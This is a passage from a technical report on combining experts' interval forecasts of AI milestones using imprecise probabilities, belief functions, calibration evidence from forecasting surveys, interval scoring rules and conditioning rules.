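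Trust can also be too high. No compatible group contains both Ana and Chloe, so their lower trusts can't add up to more than 1. An analyst who gives each of them 0.6 contradicts herself and has to lower one of the figures. Reaching the limit is less dangerous here than under discounting. With trust at the limit, 0.5 each for Ana and Chloe and 1 for Ben, the bounds for 2034 are 0.4 and 0.6, and arrival by 2080 stays at 0.8 to 1 instead of becoming certain.

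The jump also disappears. If the analyst puts a trust of 0.5 in both the expert who said "at least 0.5" and the one who said "at most 0.5", the pooled range is 0.25 to 0.75. When the first expert raises the bound to 0.51, the lower end of the pooled range rises to 0.255.

When every pair of experts is incompatible and the lower trusts sum to at most 1, the result is an average weighted by trust, with the remaining weight on ignorance. Troffaes remarks that this total conflict is common when each expert gives a single distribution, since any two different distributions are incompatible. His model therefore adds little for a survey that fits one curve to each respondent, and is more useful for a small panel whose members give ranges.

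In Troffaes's example, three experts make weak statements about the energy of a hydrogen atom, and two of them conflict. His trust intervals for the experts are 0.3 to 0.5, 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. The pooled mean energy lies between −6.92 and −0.22 electronvolts, out of a possible range of −13.6 to −0.034. The lower end is the equally weighted average of the third expert's bound of −0.24 and the lowest possible energy. Troffaes accepts this vagueness because the method can't remove imprecision that all the experts share.

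He admits that nobody can observe whether the representative expert shares Ana's bounds, and says that at this stage the model "belongs to the realm of fantasy". He therefore interprets the weights as how often the analyst would be willing to follow each group. The trust in Ana then depends on her place in this panel, so the analyst has to reconsider it when the panel changes. He also suggests splitting an expert with uneven knowledge into several "sub-experts". For AI milestones, the analyst could assign someone inside a leading laboratory high trust for her bounds on the next five years and low trust for her bounds on 2060.

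If the analyst has no evidence about the experts' reliability, consistent groups seem the safest choice, provided she reports which groups she found. Troffaes's model is better if she can defend her trust figures to someone who hasn't seen the forecasts.

### Tightening loose bounds

Suppose an expert gives a probability range for each of three periods: 0.1 to 0.3 for early, 0.2 to 0.4 for middle, and 0.1 to 0.9 for late or never. The first two probabilities add up to between 0.3 and 0.7, so the third must also lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Replacing 0.1 to 0.9 with this narrower range leaves the set of admissible distributions unchanged.

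This is natural extension, which replaces the bound on each event A with the minimum found in the coherence test:

minimise P(A), subject to P(B) ≥ L(B) for every event B that has a bound

In betting terms, the upper bounds of 0.3 on early and 0.4 on middle commit the expert to paying up to 0.7 for a ticket on "not early" and up to 0.6 for a ticket on "not middle". Together the tickets cost 1.3 and pay 2 if the milestone comes late or never, and 1 otherwise. She gets at least 1 back in every case, so she is in effect paying 0.3 for a ticket on "late or never", although she quoted only 0.1 for it.

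The analyst also needs bounds on the pairs of periods. Each is one minus the upper bound of the remaining period.

| Event | Loose bound | Its weight | Tightened bound | Its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Late or never | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Early or middle | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Early, or late or never | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
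| Middle, or late or never | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Frame | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The loose table has a negative Möbius weight, but the tightened table is a belief function. An analyst who ran the Möbius test before tightening the table would have started an unnecessary and more laborious repair.

Tightening doesn't always produce a belief function. Vu and colleagues cite a proof that ranges on single outcomes always give a 2-monotone table if some distribution fits them. The envelope of the three experts who each ruled out a period is such a table, and its bounds are already tight, but its frame has a negative weight, so it isn't a belief function.

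Natural extension also assumes that all the bounds hold at once. That is reasonable for one expert, and for an envelope, because every expert's distribution satisfies the envelope's bounds. If the range for "early" comes from one expert and the range for "middle" from another, tightening amounts to intersecting their forecasts, and the analyst should do it only if she accepts that.

### Whether a belief function is necessary

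The analyst needs to convert a coherent table into a belief function only if she wants to apply Dempster's rule or to read the masses as amounts of evidence. For most other purposes, she can work directly with the credal set.

The lowest expected value of a contract is particularly easy to calculate when the table is the envelope of a panel's distributions, because it is the smallest of the experts' own expected values. The calculation needs only the experts' distributions, which for 100 experts and four periods means 400 numbers. For the contract that both experts valued at 1 million, it gives exactly 1 million, unlike the Choquet integral.

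Evidence theory is also a weaker reason for conversion than it first appears. Montes, Miranda and Vicig, in *Outer approximating coherent lower probabilities with belief functions*, prefer belief functions partly because their masses have a clear interpretation as evidence. But a mass produced by an optimisation doesn't correspond to anything an expert observed. If the program puts 0.1 on "by 2030 or from 2041 to 2060", no one on the panel has evidence for that combination. Combining such masses with Dempster's rule as if they were independent evidence would be hard to justify.

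### Finding the closest belief function

If the analyst needs a belief function, she should look for an outer approximation, which raises no event's lower bound and therefore keeps every admissible distribution. Raising lower bounds would exclude some of these distributions without any new information.

Montes and colleagues find the closest such belief function by choosing masses m(B) that minimise the total fall in the bounds:

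minimise Σ [L(E) − Bel(E)], over all events E

subject to m(B) ≥ 0, Σ m(B) = 1, and Bel(E) ≤ L(E) for every event E

A solution always exists, because putting all the mass on the frame satisfies every constraint. Quaeghebeur's *Completely monotone outer approximations of lower probabilities on finite possibility spaces* rewrites the objective in terms of the masses. On a frame with n outcomes, mass on a set of k outcomes adds to the belief in 2^(n−k) events. With four periods, each unit of mass counts eight times on a single period, four times on a pair, twice on a set of three and once on the frame. The program therefore puts mass on the smallest sets that the constraints permit.

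In the example with two experts over four periods, the envelope gave lower bounds of 0.15 to each period, 0.5 to the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, and 0.65 to every set of three periods. Keeping 0.15 on each period uses 0.6 of the mass and leaves 0.4. Each set of three contains 0.45 from its single periods, so the pairs inside it can hold at most 0.2 between them. The analyst can put 0.1 on each of the four pairs, or 0.2 on {1, 2} and 0.2 on {3, 4}. The first solution lowers four pair bounds by 0.1 each and the second lowers two by 0.2 each, so the total reduction is 0.4 in both.

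No outer approximation by a belief function can lose less than 0.4 in total. The bounds of {1, 2} and {1, 3} failed the 2-monotonicity test by 0.2, so any 2-monotone outer approximation has to lower them by at least that much in total. The same applies to {2, 4} and {3, 4}. Since this argument uses only 2-monotonicity, an analyst who needs just that property can't avoid the loss either.

In some examples, an analyst would lose less information if, instead of requiring a belief function, she required only 2-monotonicity, which Montes and colleagues studied in their earlier paper. The best 2-monotone approximations also keep the bounds of all single outcomes, whereas a belief function may lower some of them even when no other belief function improves on it. However, finding a 2-monotone approximation takes a larger program, with 12,554 constraints for ten periods compared with 2,048 for belief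 functions.

### Choosing between equally close answers

Any mixture of the two solutions for the four periods has the same total loss, so there are infinitely many solutions. The table also includes the mirror image of the second solution and a simpler method that assigns all mass not on single periods to the frame. All four solutions keep a mass of 0.15 on each period.

| Where the other 0.4 goes | By the end of 2040 | By 2030 or from 2041 to 2060 | Total loss |
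|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on each of the four pairs | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 on {1, 2} and 0.2 on {3, 4} | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 on {1, 3} and 0.2 on {2, 4} | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All on the frame | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.6 |

An analyst using software won't see the choice without looking for it. Quaeghebeur ran one problem through two solvers and got different belief functions with the same total loss. In another of his examples, all six pairs of four outcomes had a lower bound of 1/3. The solver kept two at 1/3 and reduced two to 1/6 and two to zero, although nothing in the input distinguished one pair from another.

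Miranda, Montes and Vicig (2021), in *On the selection of an optimal outer approximation*, compare several ways to choose among solutions. One is to take the solutions with the smallest total loss and pick the one with the smallest sum of squared losses. That sum is 0.04 for the even split and 0.08 for the solution on two pairs, so this rule selects the even split. Another criterion, specificity, favours solutions that put more mass on small sets. It can't separate the first three rows of the table, because all of them put 0.6 on single periods and 0.4 on pairs.

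For a milestone forecast, the second row seems better than the even split. Both experts gave arrival by 2040 a probability of exactly 0.5, and the second row keeps that value. The even split widens it to an interval to be more precise about "by 2030 or from 2041 to 2060", which hardly anyone will ask about. The second row is also the p-box obtained by slicing the two experts' cumulative curves, so in this case the analyst could have found it without an optimiser.

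The general method is to decide which event matters most and add a constraint that keeps its bound exact. Montes and colleagues prove that this is possible for any single event. The constraint may increase the total loss. In one of their examples, preserving the bound on one pair raises the loss from 0.3 to 0.5. In the four-period example, the constraint on arrival by 2040 does not increase the loss, and it leaves the second row as the only solution with the smallest loss.

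If two events matter, averaging the best solution for each can produce a belief function that could still be improved. In an example from Montes and colleagues, two approximations each keep a different event exact and neither can be improved, but a third belief function is at least as good as their average for every event and better for some. It is safer to publish both solutions and use the higher belief for each event. For the two experts, the second and third rows together recover every bound in the envelope.

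### Why deleting negative weights is unsafe

A repair that looks simpler is to set the negative weights to zero and divide the rest by their new total. This happens to work for the three experts who each ruled out one of three periods. The weights are 0.5 on each pair of periods and −0.5 on the frame. Deleting the negative weight and rescaling gives 1/3 on each pair, which lowers every pair's bound and raises no bound.

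Now suppose each of these experts gives 10% to a fourth period and divides the other 90% as before:

- (0.45, 0.45, 0, 0.1)
- (0.45, 0, 0.45, 0.1)
- (0, 0.45, 0.45, 0.1)

The envelope has a weight of 0.1 on the fourth period, 0.45 on each pair of the first three periods, and 0.90 − 1.35 = −0.45 on the first three together. Deleting the negative weight leaves a total of 1.45. Rescaling to a total of 1 gives each pair 0.31 and the fourth period 0.07, which raises the lower bound on the first three periods from 0.90, the value all three experts gave, to 0.93.

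The fourth period's belief and plausibility are now both 0.07, although every expert gave it a probability of 0.10. The new bounds therefore exclude every forecast they were meant to summarise. If the fourth period stands for "never", a planner using these bounds would underestimate its probability by almost a third.

Deletion can also make the aggregate vaguer than necessary. For the two experts over four periods, it raises no bound but lowers the bounds by a total of 2.13, more than five times the 0.4 needed.

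A safe method moves mass only from a set to a larger one containing it, so belief in an event can fall but never rise. *Faithful Approximations of Belief Functions* (2013) uses this condition to define when a simplified belief function is consistent with the original. Quaeghebeur has a similar method for tables with negative weights. It works upwards from the smallest sets and, when it reaches a negative weight, reduces the masses on that set's subsets just enough to cancel the negative weight.

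For the three experts, the masses on the pairs sum to 1.35, but the total for the first three periods can be only 0.90, so the analyst multiplies each pair's mass by two thirds. This puts 0.3 on each pair and leaves the fourth period with the 0.1 that all the experts gave it. The lower bound on the first three periods is again 0.90. For the two experts over four periods, the same method halves the mass on each pair from 0.2 to 0.1, which gives the even split.

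## Evidence on how well expert intervals and their pooled forms perform

Bounds that satisfy every axiom can still be wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if her stated confidence matches her record, so her 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. None of the pooling rules includes a test of calibration, and discounting requires a reliability figure from outside the forecast. The few AI forecasts that can now be checked provide some evidence, though more about experts' central estimates than their ranges.

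### Carlini's 90% ranges

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked his website's readers about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for a probability on half of them, and on the other half for a low and a high value that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the other participants in a recognised programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would have beaten.

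Less than three months later, before any answers could be graded, Carlini (2025) found in *AI forecasting retrospective* that the ranges for the programming question were so narrow and scattered that no value lay inside more than half of them. At least half of the readers will therefore be wrong whatever the outcome, although they all claimed 90% confidence and any of them could have answered "0 to 100".

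One such question isn't enough to establish that the readers are overconfident, because calibrated people who rely on the same evidence will sometimes all miss together. But Carlini reports the same overconfidence on every question. If, on every question, no value lies inside more than half of the ranges, the average hit rate across all questions can't exceed 50%, and shared evidence no longer explains the gap between the hit rate and the readers' stated confidence.

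The true hit rate may be even lower, and nobody can know it before the first questions come due in 2027. The respondents were also readers of a personal website rather than a selected panel, so the 50% ceiling may not apply to professional forecasters.

### Graded forecasts of AI progress

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Four of those 38 concerned AI: three benchmark scores (MATH for mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge, and QuALITY for reading long texts) and the date of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

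| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The two groups' averages across the four outcomes are 9.7% and 24.6%. If the benchmark figures are probabilities of a score at least as high as the one achieved, a calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions. Four outcomes that depend on the same technology are a small sample, but both groups underestimated progress in all four.

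The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

The institute's standing panel has made similar errors about AI. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is smaller than the percentages suggest, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five,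 and earlier models had together already solved three. The panel's forecasts of METR's task lengths, described at the start of the report, were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public, whose median forecast for task length at the end of 2026, three hours, was already too low before the survey closed.

A different group of forecasters did better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, who predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

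| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
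| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Half of these people thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the tournament's superforecasters did. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. The direction of the error evidently depends on the panel and the question, so an analyst can't correct every AI forecast by moving it a few years earlier.

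These results test how accurate the median forecasts were, but not whether the ranges were the right width. A median can be close to the outcome even if the range around it is much too narrow or much too wide.

The one favourable report on ranges, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares events with the answers of 352 experts in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and finds that the group's 90% ranges had been wrong only once, on the video game Angry Birds. A range for a whole panel can do much better than its members' own ranges because it also reflects the disagreement between them. The test was also lenient, since a range that extends to 2040 can't yet be shown to end too early. According to the article, a second survey, from 2022, spoiled the good impression.

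Nobody can yet score the tournament's ranges for the arrival of advanced AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 90% ranges of 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and 2029 to 2097 for all experts. Advanced AI here means a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a classic Atari game quickly. If such a system arrived in 2033, only the experts' range would contain the date.

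Some answers were inconsistent with each other, which can be checked without knowing the outcomes. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that by 2070 the world economy would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% within a single year. The median for the same growth by 2100 was 3%. The probability of an event can't fall when the deadline is later, so used as bounds these two medians incur sure loss. As the section on cumulative curves explained, taking medians can't create this inconsistency. If the same 78 people answered both questions, at least one of them must have given the later deadline a lower probability. The difference in wording may explain this, since one of the questions introduced the growth as the definition of "transformative AI".

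### From a hit rate to a discount

Suppose an expert's past 90% ranges contained the truth half of the time, the highest rate that Carlini's readers can achieve on the programming question. She now gives a 90% range for a milestone, and the analyst represents it as a simple support function. Discounting by a reliability r lowers the belief in the range from 0.9 to 0.9r. Setting 0.9r = 0.5 to match her record gives r ≈ 0.56, and the remaining 0.5 of the mass goes to the whole frame.

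That calculation leaves out lucky hits. If a range based on worthless evidence still contains the truth a fifth of the time, the expected hit rate is 0.9r + 0.2(1 − r), which equals 0.5 when r is 0.43. The choice between 0.56 and 0.43 depends on which of the two readings of a belief function the analyst adopts. 0.56 suits an analyst who treats belief as a lower bound on probability and wants it to match the hit rate. Dempster's rule requires the probability that the evidence is sound, so 0.43 is the better figure there, although the rate of lucky hits is hard to measure.

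A shorter record justifies a lower r. Denœux requires a belief to stay below the long-run frequency in 95% of repeated samples, which means calculating r from the lower confidence limit of the hit rate instead of the hit rate itself. With 50 hits in 100 ranges, this limit is 0.41, and r falls from 0.56 to 0.46. With four hits in eight, the limit is 0.19 and r is 0.21. These figures assume that forecasts hit or miss independently, but eight forecasts of benchmark scores in the same year may all miss for the same reason.

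If Ana's and Chloe's 80% ranges had also been right half the time, r would be 0.625. As shown in the section on repairs, their forecasts stop contradicting each other at exactly this reliability. Here the figure would come from other questions, as Shafer requires.

Discounting treats early and late misses alike, which is a weakness if experts mostly err in one direction. Suppose that out of 100 ranges, 50 contained the date, 40 were too late and 10 were too early. The analyst could then put 0.5 on the next range, 0.4 on all earlier dates and 0.1 on later dates or never. This uses the record better than discounting, which would put the remaining 0.5 on the whole frame, but it relies more on the past pattern continuing.

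A forecaster's record on benchmarks may also have little bearing on their forecasts of dates decades away. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so short-run accuracy gave no reason to side with either the worried or the unworried participants. The finding doesn't test whether calibration at short ranges carries over to long ones, which remains unknown.

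### Combining the endpoints

Researchers who study judgement have tested simpler ways to pool ranges that don't use masses. Four of these work directly on the endpoints. Averaging takes the mean of the lower ends and the mean of the upper ends, and the median method takes the middle value of each. Enveloping keeps the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. The quartiles method takes the first quartile of the lower ends and the third quartile of the upper ends. A fifth method, probability averaging, turns each range into a distribution, averages the distributions and reads a new range from the result.

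For Ana, Ben and Chloe, these methods give very different ranges. The calculation treats each forecast as a central 80% interval. For probability averaging, it also spreads the 80% evenly over that interval.

| Method | Pooled range | Width in years |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030–2045 | 15 |
| Averaging | 2033–2053 | 20 |
| Quartiles | 2029–2063 | 34 |
| Probability averaging | 2028 or 2029 to between 2070 and 2080 | 41 to 52 |
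| Enveloping | 2028–2080 | 52 |

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017), in *Combining Interval Forecasts*, compared several simple methods with averaging. They tested the methods on simulations from a model and on forecasts that professionals had made in their own fields, and the two sets of results agreed closely. No method was best in every case, and the ranking depended on how overconfident the forecasters were and how much their forecasts depended on one another.

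In *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, Park and Budescu reanalysed two older sets of intervals. They tested averaging, medians, enveloping and probability averaging, and added trimmed averaging and quartiles, judging each by hit rate and mean squared error. All six methods reduced miscalibration to some degree. The quartile method did best because its intervals were accurate and still narrow enough to be informative.

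Averaging experts' ranges helps less when their errors are correlated. The averaged range is as wide as the experts' ranges are on average, so it can contain the true value more often only if it is better centred. Suppose every expert's range has the same width, the errors in the centres are normally distributed, and each range contains the true value half of the time. The average of four ranges then contains it 82% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 61% of the time if they have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of experts can't raise the figure above 66%. AI forecasters share much of their evidence, so averaging their endpoints is unlikely to turn overconfident ranges into calibrated ones. Methods that widen the range have a better chance.

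Averaging also works poorly when experts contradict each other. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* warns that the mean of the endpoints, trimmed or not, can understate the uncertainty when ranges don't overlap, and that a few very wide ranges can dominate it. For Ana and Chloe alone, averaging gives 2034 to 2057. That range covers only the last year of Ana's range, and it includes five years that neither expert named. The same source recommends an equal mixture of the experts' distributions as the more sophisticated approach. Under that mixture, the averaged range has a probability of at most 27%, although each expert stated 80% for their own range.

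Two of these methods, enveloping and quartiles, are closely related to probability boxes. In a box drawn around all the experts' curves, the range from enveloping has a belief of 0.8, because the upper curve is at 0.1 where the range starts and the lower curve is at 0.9 where it ends. The range from quartiles has the same belief in a box drawn around the middle half of the curves, apart from rounding in small panels. Park and Budescu's result therefore gives some support to a middle-half box like the one drawn from Adamczewski's band, but the support is indirect because their data did not concern AI or dates decades away.

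### Precedents from climate research

Climate forecasts, like forecasts of AI milestones, rely on few experts, have long horizons and concern events that happen at most once. Three studies have pooled climate scientists' judgements as imprecise probabilities or belief functions.

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise Probability Assessment of Tipping Points in the Climate System*, asked 43 scientists for probability intervals on major changes in the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and El Niño. They derived a lower bound of 0.16 on the probability of triggering at least one of these five changes if the world warms by 2 to 4°C above the level of 2000, and 0.56 if it warms by more than 4°C. Planners could use these bounds even though the scientists disagreed widely, because a substantial lower bound can justify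 precautions by itself.

Ha-Duong (2008), in *Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinions in the Transferable Belief Model*, pooled 16 experts' 1995 forecasts of climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He grouped the experts into schools of thought. He combined forecasts within each school using the cautious rule, to avoid counting shared evidence twice, and then combined the schools using the disjunctive rule, on the assumption that at least one of the competing theories is right. Comparing the result with later research, he concluded that a sensitivity below 1.5°C had become less plausible since 1995, while one above 4.5°C remained quite plausible.

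In Ha-Duong's method, the number of experts who hold a view hardly matters. For the panel of 99 experts like Ana and one like Chloe, the cautious rule reduces the 99 forecasts to one. The disjunctive rule then puts 0.64 on the two ranges together and 0.36 on the whole frame, as it would for one Ana and one Chloe. This is sensible if the 99 have all extrapolated the same benchmark, but it gives a badly informed dissenter as much weight as the other 99 combined. The result also oddly gives 0.64 support to the claim that the milestone will not arrive from 2035 to 2039, only because those years lie between the two ranges.

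The third study, *Combining Statistical and Expert Evidence Using Belief Functions* (Ben Abdallah, Mouhous-Voyneau and Denœux, 2014), combines expert projections with data to estimate the extreme sea level that coastal defences will have to withstand in a warmer climate. It derives one belief function from past measurements of extreme sea levels. It represents projections of sea-level rise from two groups of experts by a trapezoidal possibility distribution, which treats an inner range as fully possible and lets the possibility decline to zero at the ends of an outer range. It then combines the two sources by repeated random draws. AI milestones have no comparable series of past arrivals, but trends in benchmark scores could serve a similar purpose.

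All three studies show that the calculations can be done with real experts, but they don't show that the pooled bounds are accurate, because most of the events lie far in the future.

### Why ranges are hard to score

Judging forecasters by hit rate alone rewards uninformative intervals, because an expert who gives every milestone a probability interval of 0 to 1 is never wrong.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines calibration for probability ranges in a way that makes this plain. Suppose a forecaster gives lower and upper probabilities for d events, and yᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her forecasts are imprecisely calibrated if

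Σ lowerᵢ ≤ Σ yᵢ ≤ Σ upperᵢ

Someone who gives 20% to 40% for each of ten milestones passes if two, three or four of them arrive. The paper notes that the vacuous forecast always passes. A forecaster can also pass because her errors cancel. If she gives 0% to 20% to each of five events that happen, and 80% to 100% to each of five that don't, she passes because five events fall between her summed bounds of 4 and 6, although every forecast was on the wrong side of 50%.

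With few questions, the criterion can be too strict instead. AI Digest's survey of 421 forecasters, which Epoch AI analysed, also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy, and the level rose in all three. The paper suggests widening single probabilities by a fixed margin before applying the test. But because all three events happened, the upper probabilities would have to sum to 3, so a forecast could pass only if its upper probability was 1 in every area.

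The statisticians Gneiting and Raftery proposed a good solution for central intervals in 2007. The penalty is the width of the interval plus a multiple of the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so it counts against both vague intervals and narrow ones that miss. For an 80% interval the multiple is 10. If the milestone arrives in 2040, Ana's range of 2028–2034 incurs 6 + 10 × 6 = 66 points. A range of 2027–2055 incurs 28, and one of 2027–2127 incurs 100.

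Under this score, a forecaster does best by giving her true 90th percentile as the upper end of her interval. Extending the upper end by a year always adds one penalty point but removes ten if the milestone arrives later than that, so the extension is worthwhile exactly when she puts the chance of a later arrival above 10%. If she gives "never" more than a 10% chance, no finite upper end is late enough. She should instead give her probability of arrival by each of several fixed years, and each probability can be scored separately.

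An interval of this kind describes one precise distribution. Scoring a forecaster who holds a set of distributions is much harder. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) avoids the problem by turning ranges from medical experts into single probabilities and applying the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If each range is replaced by its midpoint, however, "40% to 60%" and "0% to 100%" both become 50% and get the same score. The paper also notes that a disease with no clear symptoms leads to many probabilities near 0.5, and thus to a poor score, even if the expert has done nothing wrong.

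A score is strictly proper if honest reporting gives a better expected result than any other report. The Brier score is strictly proper for single probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no real-valued score is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts.

In one version of the difficulty, an expert's honest forecast is a range of 50% to 70%, and she will report it only if it scores at least as well as any alternative under every probability in that range. If the probability is 50%, the range must therefore score at least as well as a plain "50%". But a second expert, whose honest forecast is exactly 50%, will report it only if it scores strictly better than the range at that same probability, so no score can satisfy both experts.

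Seidenfeld and his co-authors also found a way around their result by constructing a strictly proper score made up of several numbers in order of priority, where a later number matters only if the earlier ones are tied. It works for forecasters who compare options by their worst expected outcome.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute the impossibility to the expert's indecision, since different distributions in her set favour different reports. They propose that the person using the forecast tell the expert how that person will reduce a range to a single number. They credit Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) with an earlier analysis that involves decision-makers, but only those who plan for the worst case.

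Announcing a single rule does not give an expert reason to report her whole range honestly. Suppose her honest range is 60% to 80%. If the decision-maker uses the midpoint, the expert has a reason to make the midpoint 70% but no reason to get the width right. If the decision-maker is pessimistic and applies the Brier score, only the 60% matters, because the expected penalty is largest at the end nearest to even odds. Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker announce only the probabilities of choosing each of several rules. In the simplest case, the decision-maker tosses a coin after receiving the report and scores either the lower or the upper end. The expert then does best to report both ends honestly, provided she resolves her own indecision by whichever rule is chosen.

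That last condition seems demanding, and a proof can't establish whether real experts would meet it. A more practical obstacle for AI milestones is the long wait for an outcome. Chloe's range runs to 2080, so its score may come too late to influence her or help the analyst. The interval score and the coin toss are more useful for questions that resolve within a year or two, such as benchmark results, provided forecasters state ranges and not just medians.

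## Updating and deciding with a pooled belief function

A planner has to act on a pooled forecast long before anyone can score it, and revise it as years pass without the milestone. For example, slicing the probability box around the middle half of the 2023 survey's curves gave a mass of 0.01 to arrival by 2048, 0.24 to arrival by 2103, 0.35 to the whole frame, and 0.4 to arrival after 2048 or never. These masses give arrival from 2049 to 2103 a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.99.

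If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2048, one standard updating rule puts the probability that it arrives between 2049 and 2103 at 0.24 to 1, while another puts it at 0 to 1.

### Two conditioning rules

Dempster's rule of conditioning treats the news as another source, which puts all its mass on the observed event B, "not by 2048". Combining it with the forecast by Dempster's rule gives, for any event A:

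Pl(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / Pl(B)

Bel(A | B) = 1 − Pl(not A | B)

If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2048, the mass of 0.01 on arrival by 2048 is removed. The 0.24 on arrival by 2103 moves to arrival from 2049 to 2103, and the other 0.75 moves to "after 2048 or never". Dividing these two masses by their sum, 0.99, gives arrival from 2049 to 2103 a belief of 0.24 and a plausibility of 1.

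The other rule, known as the generalised Bayes rule, updates every distribution in the credal set in the ordinary way and takes the lowest and highest results:

lower = min P(A ∩ B) / P(B), over all P in the credal set

upper = max P(A ∩ B) / P(B), over all P in the credal set

Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, define conditional belief as this minimum. Gong and Meng give their closed form, in which B \ A is the part of B outside A:

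lower = Bel(A ∩ B) / (Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(B \ A))

upper = Pl(A ∩ B) / (Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(B \ A))

In the survey example, B \ A is "after 2103 or never", which has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.75. The lower bound is 0/(0 + 0.75) = 0, and the upper bound is 0.99/(0.99 + 0) = 1.

The rules differ in how they treat the 0.24. The credal set includes distributions that put all of it before 2049, such as one with probability 0.25 by 2048, zero from 2049 to 2103, and 0.75 later or never. Under that distribution, if the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2048, it has no chance of arriving by 2103. Dempster's rule moves the whole 0.24 to the later years. Gong and Meng prove that, for 2-monotone bounds, the interval from Dempster's rule always lies inside the interval from the other rule.

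### Which rule fits the passing of time

Gong and Meng distinguish learning a fact about how the world works from observing one of several possible outcomes. Suppose someone shows in 2027 that a chip shortage makes the milestone impossible before 2049. Evidence for "by 2103" then becomes evidence for 2049–2103, so it makes sense to move the 0.24 to that interval. Theorists call this revision. Waiting until 2049 and seeing no milestone is closer to what they call focusing. The milestone could have arrived before 2049, and the forecast left open how much of the 0.24 belonged to those years. Conditioning every distribution allows for every possible division of the 0.24, although it keeps even the distributions that made early arrival likely.

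Dempster's conditioning can exclude an expert's updated forecast, as the example with two experts and four periods shows. The first expert gave probabilities of 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15 to arrival by 2030, in 2031–2040, in 2041–2060, and later or never. The second gave 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35. If 2030 passes without the milestone, their probabilities for 2031–2040 become 0.41 and 0.23. Dempster's conditioning, applied to their probability box, gives the single value 0.41, while the generalised Bayes rule gives the interval from 0.23 to 0.41.

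Smets says Dempster's conditioning has no justification for sets of probabilities, and he considers criticism based on comparisons with such sets misplaced. Smets and his critics therefore agree that an analyst who reads beliefs as lower bounds on probability should condition every distribution in the set. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) supports this with seven postulates that guarantee an update on a set of distributions acts like conditioning.

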